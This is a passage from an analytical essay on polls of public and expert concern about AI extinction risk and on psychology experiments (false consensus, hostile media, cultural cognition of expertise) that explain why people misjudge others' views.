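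In 2023, YouGov asked the British public a similar question but let people choose up to three threats from a list, and 17% chose AI or robots. The list would normally produce lower figures, because people chose about two threats on average, whereas almost everyone in the open survey named three. Climate change did get a lower figure, 38% instead of 58%. AI got a higher one, so seeing it on the list probably made people more likely to choose it. Rethink Priorities suggests two possible reasons: people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, but then find it plausible, or they may think of it and fear sounding silly.

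| What people had to do | Where and when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rate their concern that AI could threaten human survival | US, September 2026 | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Describe the risk that AI could destroy humanity | US, September 2026 | 63% at least moderate |
| Agree or disagree that reducing the extinction risk should be a global priority | US, June 2023 | 59% agree |
| Give a probability of extinction from AI by 2100 | US, June 2023 | median 15%, mean 26%, commonest answer about 1% |
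| Choose up to three extinction threats from a list | Britain, 2023 | 17% choose AI or robots |
| Name three extinction threats unprompted | Britain, summer 2024 | 9% name AI |

The surveys come from different years and two countries, so wording does not explain every difference between the rows. But a majority can call AI a serious danger on a rating scale, where they can say the same of every danger, and still leave it out of their top three. Suppose everyone in a country puts the chance of extinction at 30% from nuclear war, 25% from climate change, 20% from a pandemic and 15% from AI. They would all see a serious risk from AI, but none of them would list it in their top three.

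In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. People did not have to choose between the two, so the poll doesn't measure what they would give up for either. Rethink Priorities cautions that people who agree with the extinction statement may not support the policies needed to act on it.

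### What people have in mind when they hear "AI"

Two polls in 2025 gave different impressions of American opinion on AI. Ipsos found that 42% thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, and 41% disagreed. Pew found that 50% were more concerned than excited about AI, and 10% were more excited than concerned. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* tried to explain the difference by asking 500 US adults the Ipsos question in October 2025 and having an AI interviewer ask what they had in mind when they answered.

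Most of Second Raven's respondents had judged AI by its effects on individuals, such as whether it saved them time. In this group, 62% saw more benefits than drawbacks and 10% disagreed. The other 36% had also considered effects on society, such as job losses, and only 31% of them saw more benefits, while 39% disagreed. People who already dislike AI may be more inclined to bring up its effects on society, so the difference between the groups does not prove that considering those effects changes people's minds. Overall, 20% of Second Raven's respondents disagreed with the statement, half the share in the Ipsos poll, which used the same question.

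Respondents to a question about extinction at least know which outcome to consider. Answers to questions about "AI" in general may combine opinions about chatbots, employers and killer machines, and be weak evidence of what people think about catastrophic risk.

### Where experts are calmer than the public

Experts seem to think extinction is less likely than the public does. In 2023, the public's median estimate was 15%, while the AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave a median of 5% when asked about the next 100 years. The question put to researchers covered a longer period than the public's and included permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, which should have made their answers higher.

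Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany. Each person rated 15 scenarios from the same set of 71, all describing things AI might do within ten years. Likelihood ratings run from −100 (will not happen) to +100. They are not probabilities, but they show which group expects an outcome more strongly.

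| Within ten years, AI … | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76.0 | −19.8 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24.2 | +18.1 |
| creates many jobs | +16.0 | −30.5 |
| destroys many jobs | +56.5 | +45.7 |
| is misused by criminals | +90.5 | +67.7 |
| prefers certain groups of people | +66.7 | +13.0 |

The public leaned towards expecting humans to lose control of AI, while the experts leaned against it. The experts were also much surer than the public that AI would not destroy humanity. Across all 71 scenarios, they rated the risk lower on average (+19.3, compared with +34.7 for the public, on a scale from −100 to +100) and judged the outcomes less negatively. But they expected more criminal misuse and more favouritism towards certain groups than the public did.

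Each person saw only some of the scenarios, so about 25 experts rated each one. With so few experts, a gap of about 10 points, such as the one for destroying jobs, could easily be chance, but the 56-point gap on destroying humanity is too large to be chance. Brauner and colleagues found their experts partly through their own contacts, so the sample may not represent the field.

Experts are more hopeful overall than the public about AI's effect on jobs. Second Raven cites a comparison from Stanford's 2026 AI Index in which 73% of experts, but only 23% of the public, expected a positive effect. Based on the German ratings, the reason may be that experts expected AI to destroy many jobs but also to create many, whereas the public expected only the losses.

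Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, found the same division in the United States when it asked the public and a group of technology experts whether AI's effects by 2040 would be more negative than positive. The public was more pessimistic about employment (55% against 43%), while the experts were more pessimistic about privacy (79% against 66%), elections (67% against 51%) and especially inequality of wealth (70% against 37%). The centre calls its survey of experts non-scientific, so the size of these gaps is uncertain, but their direction is consistent with the worries about misinformation and manipulation that Grace and colleagues recorded.

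Most of these comparisons are at least two years old, and experts may have become more worried since then, as the public has. In the survey Sandle reported in November 2026, more than half of AI researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 77% of the public chose slowing down or stopping. The questions differed, but majorities of both groups now seem to want slower development.

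### What people believe about other people's views

The results so far cover first-order beliefs, meaning people's own views about AI. They show how common concern about AI is, but not whether Americans know how common it is or what they think AI researchers believe.

The Politico poll comes closest to measuring a second-order belief. About half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity believe their own warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If the two samples were alike, at least about a quarter of Americans must both distrust these leaders and believe that their fears are sincere.

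We can't calculate a perception error from this because the respondents judged the sincerity of a few executives, and no survey has established what those executives privately believe. To measure the error, pollsters would have to ask people to guess, for example, what percentage of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, as researchers have done for support for climate policy. Existing polls could then show the actual percentage, though only roughly. AP-NORC's figure for Republicans is 54% and YouGov's is 66%, so if a Democrat guessed 60%, the guess would be 6 points too high by the first poll and 6 points too low by the second. A guess of 30% would be far too low by either.

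## The false-consensus experiments

People who have never seen a poll on AI can still estimate what others think about it from their own opinion. This is called *projection*. The classic experiments on projection are in Ross, Greene and House (1977), *The “False Consensus Effect”*, which gave the effect its name. As early as 1931, Katz and Allport found that students who admitted to more cheating also thought that more of their fellow students cheated.

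### Four stories and a sandwich board

Ross and colleagues gave each of 320 Stanford undergraduates one of four short stories that ended in a choice. In one, a man outside a supermarket tells the reader that a crew has just filmed them praising the store, and asks permission to use the film in a commercial. In another, a driver caught speeding can pay a $20 fine by post or contest it in court. The students estimated what percentage of their peers would choose each option, then said what they would do themselves.

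| Option | Share who chose it | Average estimate by those who chose it | Average estimate by those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the supermarket use the film | 66% | 75.6% | 57.3% |
| Write a term paper alone, not in a group | 80% | 67.4% | 45.9% |
| Pay the speeding fine | 46% | 71.8% | 51.7% |
| Vote against more money for space exploration | 40% | 47.9% | 39.0% |

In every story, the students who chose an option thought it was more popular than the other students did. The gap averaged 17 percentage points. As Ross and colleagues stress, the effect is relative, so people can still underestimate support for their own choice. For example, 80% of students preferred to write the term paper alone, but they guessed that only 67% would.

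Students might answer differently when a choice has consequences, so the team also set up a real one. It asked 80 students who had come for an experiment on "communication techniques" to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". They could refuse and still get their course credit, but 60% agreed. Those who agreed estimated on average that 62% of students would do so, which was almost exactly right, while those who refused estimated 33%, which was 27 points too low. The 29-point gap between the two groups' estimates was about the same among 104 other students who only imagined the request.

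Another of the studies is closer to AI risk because it included predictions about the future. Ross and colleagues asked 80 students to describe themselves on 34 points and to estimate how many college students were like them. On 32 of the 34, students who fit a description thought it was more common than students who did not. The gap was small for everyday habits, such as watching television, and largest for political expectations, such as whether anyone would use nuclear weapons in war within ten years. Students who expected a woman to join the Supreme Court within a decade estimated that 63% of college students expected the same, while those who did not expect it estimated that 35% did.

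The students also inferred more about people's personalities from choices they would not have made themselves. Those who refused to wear the sandwich board drew stronger conclusions about someone who had agreed than about someone who had refused, but those who agreed drew about equally strong conclusions about both. Similarly, a sceptic who thinks that concern about AI is rare may attribute a colleague's worry to the colleague's character rather than to the arguments.

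Ross and colleagues suggest several reasons for projection. People mostly know others who resemble them, and they can more easily imagine the choice they would make themselves. They also fill in missing details. A student who pictured strangers laughing at the sandwich board would refuse to wear it and expect others to refuse too. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) supports this last explanation, because it found larger effects on questions that left more room for interpretation. "Is AI dangerous?" can be read in many ways, and people who read it differently may each assume that everyone else read it as they did.

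The basic finding has held up well. *False Consensus Effect*, by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, describes a 1985 meta-analysis by Mullen and colleagues that combined 115 tests from 23 studies and found a moderate average effect. The effect was larger when people answered fewer questions and when they estimated others' choices before stating their own. A long questionnaire that starts with the respondent's own views, as many surveys on AI do, should therefore show less projection than a short one. FORRT's *The “false consensus effect”*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the original study, a successful one by the Many Labs 2 project in 2018. Zubrod and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Furnas and LaPira in which the views that lobbyists and journalists attributed to the public reflected their own.

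### Why projection can be rational

In 1989 the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that a gap between the two groups' estimates does not show that anyone has reasoned badly. In *A message from psychologists to economists*, Dawes (1999) explains the argument with two people who want to know the share of blue chips in a bag of red and blue ones. One draws a blue chip and the other a red one, so their best estimates should now differ. If a single draw gave them no information, neither would a second, nor would 100,000.

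How far apart the estimates should be depends on what the two people believed beforehand. Suppose that they considered every share of blue chips from 0% to 100% equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. Counting in whole percentages, there are 101 possible bags, each with a probability of about 0.99%, and the average share of blue is 50%. A blue chip is more likely to come from a bag with many blue chips, so drawing one raises the probability of the bag that is 80% blue to 0.99% × 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.58%. The probability of the bag that is 20% blue falls to 0.40%. Averaging over all the bags with their new probabilities gives 67%. The general formula is Laplace's rule:

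estimated share = (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Here *n* is the number of chips drawn and *k* the number that were blue. One blue chip gives 2/3, and one red chip gives 1/3.

A person's own opinion is like one chip drawn from the bag. A researcher who is concerned about AI risk and knows nobody else's view should estimate that 67% of researchers are concerned, and an equally uninformed sceptic should estimate 33%. At least one of these estimates must be wrong, even though neither person is biased. Estimates differed by 29 points among the sandwich-board students and by 17 among the readers of the four stories, both within the 33 points that Laplace's rule justifies.

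Dawes also gives a small example in which projection makes estimates more accurate. Three people answer two yes-or-no questions. One says yes to the first and no to the second, and the other two say the reverse. If everyone estimates that 50% of the group said yes to each question, the average squared error is 1/36, or 0.028. If they instead estimate 5/9 for a question they said yes to and 4/9 for one they said no to, it falls to 2/81, or 0.025. Only the two people in the majority become more accurate, with their error falling from 17 points to 11 while the dissenter's rises to 22.

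Projection therefore helps people who resemble the group they are judging. Dawes cites Hoch's finding that ordinary consumers would have predicted other consumers' answers better by relying more on their own. This was not true of business students, whose tastes were opposite to the consumers'. A typical conference author can learn something about other authors from introspection, but it may mislead a safety researcher or a committed sceptic.

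The 33-point allowance also applies only to people who know nothing else about the group. If a concerned researcher and a sceptic both know the views of the same *n* randomly chosen colleagues, their estimates should differ by 1/(*n* + 3) under Laplace's rule. That is 8 points with 10 colleagues and 4 with 20. Most AI researchers have heard the views of more than 20 colleagues, though not a random sample, so Dawes's argument alone could not easily justify a 30-point gap between concerned and sceptical researchers.

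### Do people project too much?

Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, tested whether people rely less on their own view when they have better evidence. They described the sandwich-board study to 222 students and asked what percentage of participants had agreed to wear the sign. The students then imagined meeting one participant, then three, then 20, all of whom had agreed. Before imagining any meetings, students who would have worn the sign gave estimates 20 points higher than those who would have refused. After 20 imagined meetings, the gap was still 15 points, more than three times what Laplace's rule allows. The estimates should also have been above 90% by then, but they averaged 67% among students who would have agreed and 52% among the rest.

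Another 97 students estimated the share of blue chips in an urn. Three quarters of them kept their estimate at 50% after the first blue chip, although by Laplace's rule it should have risen to 67%. This is strong evidence that projection doesn't come from sound statistical reasoning. People who ignore a single chip but rely heavily on their own opinion aren't following Laplace's rule, even if their estimates sometimes agree with it.

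In a further experiment, Krueger and Clement showed 97 students how one randomly chosen person had responded to the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly". The students' own answers shifted their estimates of how many people agreed by 21 points, and the stranger's by only 10, even though a stranger's answer is as informative as one's own. The students expected the stranger to project but apparently did not notice that they were doing it themselves.

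Warning people about projection did not help much. Krueger and Clement asked 122 students about 40 statements from a personality test, such as "I like poetry". For every statement, students who agreed with it gave higher estimates of how common agreement was than students who disagreed did. The gap averaged 13 points among students who received no help and 9 points among those who had read an explanation of the bias and saw the correct figure after each estimate. That reduction could be due to chance. Dawes was partly right, though, because projection accounted for what little accuracy the students had. Once Krueger and Clement removed the influence of the students' own answers, the students' estimates had almost no relation to the true percentages.

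Dawes later accepted that giving one's own view more weight than another person's is an error. But the students in these experiments had no money at stake, and some may not have believed that 20 strangers had all agreed to wear a silly sign. Economists therefore ran experiments with real choices and cash. In *The False Consensus Effect Disappears if Representative Information and Monetary Incentives Are Given* (2000), Engelmann and Strobel had groups of 16 people make simple decisions, such as whether to take their payment now or a month later with 10% interest. In half the rounds, participants saw the choices of four randomly chosen group members and then estimated those of the other eleven. In those rounds they gave their own choice less weight than the others' choices, the opposite of a false-consensus effect.

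The money was at most part of the reason. In a follow-up, *The False Consensus Effect* (2004), Engelmann and Strobel put 128 students in Bonn into groups of four. Each student decided whether to hold a lottery, in which all four members paid €2 and one of them won €10. The students then estimated how many of the twelve people in three other groups had chosen a lottery, and an exact answer earned €15. Some students first learned how many lotteries their own group had chosen. Others saw only their own balance, from which they could work out the number. For example, a student who had chosen a lottery and ended up with €16 could infer that exactly one other member had done the same.

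In groups where members had made different choices, the two versions gave opposite results. When students received the number directly, those who had chosen a lottery gave lower estimates than those who hadn't in seven of nine groups. When students had to work it out, those who had chosen a lottery gave higher estimates in all ten groups. Both versions offered the same €15. Most students who saw only their balance seem not to have realised that it contained useful information, and they spent less time on their estimates than the others.

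Krueger and Clement's students projected even with the evidence in front of them, so ease of access cannot fully explain the effect. Still, the Bonn experiment probably resembles arguments about AI more closely. Surveys of researchers are public, but people who say that "most experts" are worried have rarely just looked one up. They may rely on their own opinion without realising that they could easily find better evidence.

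Estimates can be less accurate even when people project less. In the Bonn experiment, students who received the number directly were off by 3.1 people on average, compared with 2.7 for those who saw only their balance. The first group probably relied too much on the choices of three other people, a sample so small that it is often unrepresentative. A researcher who generalised from three colleagues' views on AI risk to the whole field would be making the same mistake.

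### Small shares look larger than they are

Some errors in guessing other people's opinions have little to do with the guesser's own. People generally overestimate small proportions and underestimate large ones, according to a 2018 study by Landy and colleagues that Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025) cite in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*. This makes some sense, because someone unsure of a number is safer guessing near the middle of the scale. Similarly, after ten red chips in a row, Laplace's rule gives an 8% chance, rather than zero, that the next chip is blue.

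To see how large such errors could be, suppose that people's guesses lie a third of the way from the true figure to 50%. They would guess 30% when the truth is 20%, and 70% when it is 80%. For the 3% of AI researchers who named existential risk as their main worry, they would guess 19%, which is 16 points too high. For the 47% who put the probability of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more, they would guess 48%, which is almost right. Both guesses would come from the same habit of shifting towards 50%, which need not have anything to do with AI.

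Opinion on climate change fits this pattern fairly well. Geiger and colleagues surveyed 3,653 people in 11 countries, and in every country people underestimated how many of their compatriots held views in line with climate science. The error was smallest in Indonesia, at 7.5 points, and largest in Brazil, at 20.8 points. Indonesia also had the smallest share of people with such views, 71%, and Brazil the largest, 88%. If guesses fell a third of the way from the true share to 50%, they would be 7 points too low in Indonesia and 13 in Brazil. That would account for almost all of the error in Indonesia but leave about 8 points unexplained in Brazil.

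Researchers can check for this habit by also asking about a share of similar size that is unrelated to opinions on AI, such as the proportion of AI researchers who work in Canada. If people overestimate both figures by 15 points, they probably have no particular misconception about researchers' fears.

### Why the minority looks more deluded

Projection can make one side look much worse informed than the other even when both project equally. Suppose that 20% of a field is concerned about AI risk. Everyone's estimate gives 70% of the weight to the true share and 30% to their own view, counted as 100% for a concerned person and 0% for a sceptic:

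concerned: 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 100% = 44%

sceptical: 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 0% = 14%

People concerned about AI risk overestimate the share of the field that agrees with them by 24 points, while sceptics underestimate that share by only 6. Both groups are equally biased, since each shifts its estimate 30% of the way from the true figure of 20% toward its own view. The sceptics' error is smaller because their view, counted as 0%, is closer to 20% than the concerned group's, counted as 100%, so the gap doesn't show that sceptics are more realistic. If 80% of the field were concerned, the sceptics would be off by 24 points and the concerned by 6.

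| True share concerned | Concerned people's estimate (error) | Sceptics' estimate (error) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 32% (+29) | 2% (−1) |
| 20% | 44% (+24) | 14% (−6) |
| 47% | 63% (+16) | 33% (−14) |
| 80% | 86% (+6) | 56% (−24) |

The 3% and 47% in the table are again the two survey results for AI researchers. If participants estimated how many researchers name existential risk as their main worry, the concerned would appear far more biased than the sceptics. If they estimated how many put the risk at 10% or more, the two sides would look about equally wrong. The gap between the two sides' estimates is 30 points in every row, so it measures projection better than either side's error does.

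People also tend to overestimate small shares, which makes the comparison even more misleading. If everyone in the field mistook the true 20% for 30% before projecting their own views, the concerned would say 51% and the sceptics 21%. The sceptics would be only one point off because their two errors nearly cancelled out.

Something similar happened with the term papers in Ross and colleagues' study. The 20% of students who preferred to write in a group guessed that 54% would share their preference, 34 points too high. The students who preferred to write alone guessed that 33% would prefer a group, 13 points too high. Projection can explain the 21-point gap between the two guesses, but not why the majority also overestimated the minority. It is as if all the students had started from a figure of about 42% and given their own preference a weight of about a fifth.

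Projection also cannot explain why people sometimes underestimate support for their own side, as when partisans see hostile coverage and conclude that the public has turned against them. A 2022 forecasting tournament collected the data needed to tell these errors apart on AI risk.

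## Experiments on hostile media and on who counts as an expert

People can also judge what others think from the news. Partisans tend to see news coverage as slanted against them. If they also believe the coverage persuades other people, they may underestimate their side's support, whereas projection would lead them to overestimate it. Psychologists and communication researchers have tested both tendencies, though on subjects other than AI.

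### Two sides watch the same news

In September 1982, soon after the Israeli army moved into West Beirut, Lebanese militiamen massacred civilians in two refugee camps there. Vallone, Ross and Lepper, in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), showed 144 Stanford students 36 minutes of American network news about the massacre. Sixty-eight of the students called themselves generally pro-Israeli, 27 pro-Arab and 49 neutral or mixed. On average, the pro-Israeli students assigned Israel 22% of the responsibility for the massacre, and the pro-Arab students assigned it 57%.

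| Judgement after watching | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Share of references to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| Share of references to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Share of neutral viewers who would become more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

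Each side thought the programmes favoured the other. Vallone and colleagues had expected this for two reasons. The first is that people who are sure their side is right will find a balanced report unfair, even if they agree with their opponents about what was in it.

The second explanation is that the two sides may notice or remember different things. The pro-Arab students recalled more favourable than unfavourable references to Israel, while the pro-Israeli students recalled more than three times as many unfavourable references as favourable ones. The two sides still disagreed about fairness after Vallone and colleagues adjusted for these differences, so both explanations seem right.

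The neutral students' answers were closer to those of the pro-Israeli students, but this doesn't show that the pro-Israeli students were right. Neutral students who knew more about the conflict rated the coverage about midway between the two sides, and nobody had measured its actual slant. Among partisans on both sides, those who rated themselves as better informed saw more hostility in the coverage.

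Both sides also expected the news to turn neutral viewers against them. *Hostile Media Perceptions* (Christen, Kannaovakun and Gunther, 2002) describes a similar study by Perloff in 1989, in which neutral students watched news footage of the war in Lebanon and did not change their attitudes to either side.

### How strong the effect is, and when it disappears

Vallone and colleagues chose the Beirut massacre after failing to find the effect with a less emotive subject. Three days before the 1980 presidential election, they telephoned 160 registered voters, and 66% said the media had generally been fair. Among those who saw favouritism, 89% thought it went against their candidate. But after the election, the team showed supporters of both candidates specific articles and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few of these supporters still felt strongly about the result.

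Later studies found a smaller effect than the Beirut experiment. Hansen and Kim (2011) combined 34 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.30. In *The Hostile Media Effect*, Krismer (2020) criticised them for their statistical methods and for mixing experiments with surveys about the media in general. Krismer's own meta-analysis included only experiments in which both sides judged the same material. Across 23 studies, the two sides' average ratings differed by 0.67 standard deviations. The older correlation corresponds to a difference of about 0.62 standard deviations, so the two analyses roughly agree despite their different methods.

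A difference of 0.67 means that if we picked one person from each side at random, each would see the coverage as more favourable to the other side than their opponent did about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The Beirut study is a poor guide to how strongly people usually react, because its effect was the largest in Krismer's analysis, at 2.24 standard deviations, or about 94% on the same measure. Effects were smaller in more recent studies, although Krismer found no sign that journals had favoured positive results.

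The effect may also depend on how many people seem likely to see the text. Gunther and Schmitt (2004), in *Mapping Boundaries of the Hostile Media Effect*, gave supporters and opponents of genetically modified foods identical information, presented either as a news story or as a student's essay. Both sides saw the news story as biased against them. The effect disappeared with the essay, and there was some evidence that readers found the text more supportive of their own view. Gunther and Schmitt suggest that people judge a news story partly by its possible effect on a large audience, which a student's essay is unlikely to have.

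Krismer's analysis somewhat supports this explanation. The average effect was 0.71 for material that seemed to have a wide audience and about 0.30 for material that did not, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. If reach does matter, people might accept a survey of AI researchers in a journal but see the same results as biased when they appear on the evening news.

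### From the slant of the news to the opinions of others

Seeing bias in the news leads people to misjudge public opinion only if they also think the news affects what others believe. Communication researchers call this the *persuasive press inference*. McLeod, Wise and Perryman (2017), in *Thinking about the media*, break it down into the assumptions that the few stories a person sees are typical, that most other people see similar ones, and that those people are persuaded.

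McLeod and colleagues describe Mutz and Soss's 1997 study of a newspaper that campaigned on a local issue. Readers didn't change their own opinions, but they thought other people had. In experiments by Gunther and colleagues, people who read a slanted article estimated that public opinion leaned the same way as the article.

Such results could have simpler explanations. An article might change readers' own opinions, which they then project onto others, or readers might think that journalists reflect public opinion instead of shaping it. In one experiment, researchers told some participants that an article would reach many people and told others that it would reach few. McLeod and colleagues report that the article's slant was related to participants' estimates of public opinion only when they thought the article had a wide reach. This favours the persuasive press inference, because a change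 in the reader's own opinion should not depend on how many others read the article.

In *Effects of News Slant and Base Rate Information on Perceived Public Opinion* (1999), Gunther and Christen varied both a story's slant and the information it gave about what the majority thought. The slant affected readers' estimates of public opinion even when it contradicted that information. Other experiments have found that readers do use poll results. But a journalist who correctly reports that the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% could still leave readers with the wrong impression if the rest of the article is alarming or dismissive.

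### Which force is stronger?

If partisans see coverage as hostile and think it persuades others, their estimates of others' opinions should shift away from their own view, whereas projection should shift those estimates towards it.

| | Projection alone | Hostile coverage alone |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned people | overestimate concern | underestimate concern |
| Sceptics | underestimate concern | overestimate concern |

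Christen and colleagues tested the two predictions during a strike at the delivery company UPS in 1997. They sent the same balanced article about the dispute to UPS managers and to workers in the Teamsters union, and 84 managers and 51 union members replied. Each side thought the article favoured the other. The respondents then estimated how many Americans supported the strike, choosing from ten bands ranging from 0–10% to 91–100%.

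Taking the middle of each band, the union members put support for the strikers at about 64% and the managers put it at about 46%. If the article had determined these estimates, the union members' should have been lower. A Gallup poll had found that 55% of Americans backed the strikers, so the union members were about 9 points too high and the managers about 9 points too low. Gallup asked a slightly different question, which side people supported. Still, the 18-point gap between the two groups' estimates is about what projection produced in the four stories by Ross and colleagues.

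Projection was therefore stronger than any inference from the article. But Christen and colleagues had no comparison group of managers and union members who made their estimates without reading it. The two sides' estimates might have been even further apart without the article, and a single article may have little effect on people who have followed a dispute for weeks.

The team also gave the article to 122 students, most of whom had no strong feelings about the strike. Those who thought it favoured the union gave higher estimates of public support, and this held after adjustment for their own opinions and attitudes. But the students' estimates correlated more strongly with their own opinions (0.34) than with the slant they perceived (0.24).

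Other studies also found both effects, but their relative strength varied. Gunther, Christen and colleagues (2001), in *Congenial Public, Contrary Press, and Biased Estimates of the Climate of Opinion*, asked people on both sides of the dispute over laboratory research on primates what the public thought. Participants projected their own views, but the slant they saw in the news also affected their estimates. In a 2002 study of physician-assisted suicide, supporters who saw the coverage as friendly or neutral thought the public agreed with them, while those who saw it as hostile thought the public was against them. McLeod and colleagues also cite a 2010 study by Huge and Glynn in which projection was again the stronger effect.

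The two effects can mask each other. In the earlier example where 20% of a group was concerned about AI risk, projection led concerned people to estimate 44% and sceptics 14%. Suppose that both sides also see hostile coverage, and that it shifts each side's estimate by 15 points away from its own view. Both would then estimate 29%. The concerned people's error would fall from 24 points to 9, while the sceptics' would rise from 6 points to 9. A researcher who only compared the two sides' estimates would find no difference and might wrongly conclude that neither effect was present.

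The persuasive press inference may not offset projection in people who choose their own news. McLeod and colleagues describe a study by Goldman and Mutz in which people thought that the news sources they used often supported their political views. Someone who mainly follows commentators worried about AI may see that concern in the coverage and assume that the coverage persuades everyone else. In that case, the inference would add to projection.

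### News about AI

No published experiment appears to have shown people concerned about AI risk and people sceptical of it the same news report on the subject and asked whether it was biased. Any claim that these two groups would react like the students who watched the Beirut coverage is therefore an inference.

Experiments on AI and hostile media have mostly studied AI as the author of news rather than its subject. In *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite* (2025), for example, readers saw AI journalists as less biased than human ones but trusted them less. This is weak evidence of how readers would respond to a human journalist's story about extinction from AI.

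Surveys give some reason to expect partisan reactions. *In AI We Trust* (2025) uses a representative survey of US adults and reports that the relationship between people's media diets and their trust in those responsible for managing AI differed between liberals and conservatives. But people choose what they read, so the survey cannot show that liberals and conservatives would judge the same report differently.

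Some of the slant that people see in AI coverage may be real. PsyPost's *Liberal media outlets display a higher aversion to artificial intelligence* (2023) describes a study by Yi, Goenka and Pandelaere of newspaper articles. According to Neuroscience News, the articles date from May 2019 to May 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and the researchers selected them with terms such as "algorithm", so few are likely to be about extinction. To measure how far readers misjudge slant, an experiment would have to use a report whose slant was known.

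The strength of the effect would probably depend on the audience. Christen and colleagues found it among managers and union members, but not among students who only leaned towards one side. They suggest that belonging to an organisation involved in the dispute matters more than having a strong opinion. If so, staff at AI companies and members of campaign groups should see more hostility in the coverage than ordinary voters do.

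The persuasive press inference also applies better to beliefs about the public than about experts, because few people would suppose that AI researchers learn from television how dangerous AI is. News may influence beliefs about researchers more directly, through the people journalists quote. Readers then have to decide which of those people are experts.

### Who counts as an expert?

Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011), in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, tested whether people's values affect whom they count as an expert. They surveyed about 1,500 American adults and compared two groups. *Hierarchical individualists* favour traditional authority and free markets, and tend to doubt that climate change is dangerous. *Egalitarian communitarians* favour equality and collective responsibility, and tend to think it is dangerous.

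Participants imagined that a friend wanted to know whether the author of a book on climate change was a credible expert. The author was fictional and had the same credentials for every participant: a doctorate from one elite university, a professorship at another and membership of the US National Academy of Sciences. Participants were randomly assigned to read an excerpt in which the author said either that human activity was clearly causing dangerous warming or that the evidence was still too uncertain to tell.

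When the author warned of danger, egalitarian communitarians were over 70 percentage points more likely than hierarchical individualists to agree that the author was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. When the author called the evidence uncertain, hierarchical individualists were over 50 points more likely to agree. The gaps were similar for excerpts about gun laws and smaller for excerpts about nuclear waste.

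It can be reasonable to trust someone less because they disagree with you. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that a claim is true and, after seeing the author's credentials, 90% sure that the author is competent. Suppose also that competent authors are right nine times out of ten and incompetent ones only half the time. By the rules of probability, the reader should then be 93% sure that the author is competent if the author supports the claim, but only 82% sure if the author rejects it.

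That is a difference of 11 points, far below the gaps Kahan and colleagues found. The comparison is loose, because they counted how many people agreed that the author was an expert, not how sure each person was. A small loss of confidence could make many people change their answer. But it is hard to see how this could explain a 70-point gap for a scientist with such strong credentials.

If people recognise experts in this way, two readers can know what every researcher in a field thinks and still disagree about what "most experts" think. Suppose 40 of 100 AI researchers are concerned about AI risk and 60 are sceptical, and each reader accepts as experts 90% of the researchers who share their view but only half of the others.

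| | Concerned researchers accepted | Sceptical researchers accepted | Share of "experts" who are concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned reader | 36 of 40 | 30 of 60 | 55% |
| Sceptical reader | 20 of 40 | 54 of 60 | 27% |

The concerned reader would say that most experts are concerned, while the sceptic would say that about a quarter are. In a survey, this 28-point gap would look like a false-consensus effect. But the two readers disagree only about whom to count as an expert. Neither has misjudged what any researcher thinks, and neither needs to have projected their own opinion.

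Readers can easily find respectable reasons not to count some AI researchers as experts. For example, safety researchers are self-selected, and many other researchers are unfamiliar with the arguments for AI risk. The experiment suggests that people will apply such objections more strictly to researchers they disagree with.

No one has tested whether they do so for AI. Climate change and guns had divided Americans along political lines for years before the experiment, whereas the partisan gap on AI is still fairly small. Concern about AI may not follow the same values, since someone who dislikes regulation may still fear losing control of a machine. A direct test would give every participant the same description of an AI researcher and vary only the researcher's stated probability of catastrophe.

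Surveys can avoid much of the problem by naming a specific group in the question. Respondents asked what share of "AI experts" put the risk at 10% or more can each imagine a different group. If they are asked instead about authors at a particular conference, even respondents who think those authors are unqualified can guess, and researchers can compare the guesses with the authors' own answers.

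## The 2022 survey that asked language researchers to predict one another's views

In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed their own field, natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2023) reports what 327 researchers thought about 32 disputed statements, and how many of their colleagues they expected to agree with each one. Four of the statements concern AGI and the largest effects AI might have, so the survey directly measures perception error on these subjects.

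Respondents predicted the views of researchers who had co-authored at least two papers in the previous three years at the main venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's professional society. This group had about 6,300 members. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 belonged to the group, or about 5% of it, and the published results cover only those 327.

For each statement, respondents chose "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree". They had no neutral option, but could say that the question made no sense or that they knew too little. After each block of statements, they predicted what percentage of the group would choose "agree" or "weakly agree", using five 20-point bands from 0–20% to 80–100%. To average the predictions, Michael and colleagues counted each band as its midpoint, so 0–20% became 10%.

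The survey asked language researchers to predict one another's views because mistakes about colleagues' opinions can waste effort. A researcher may spend pages defending a view that nearly everyone shares, or build an argument on a premise that most readers reject.

### Philosophers and blog readers tried it first

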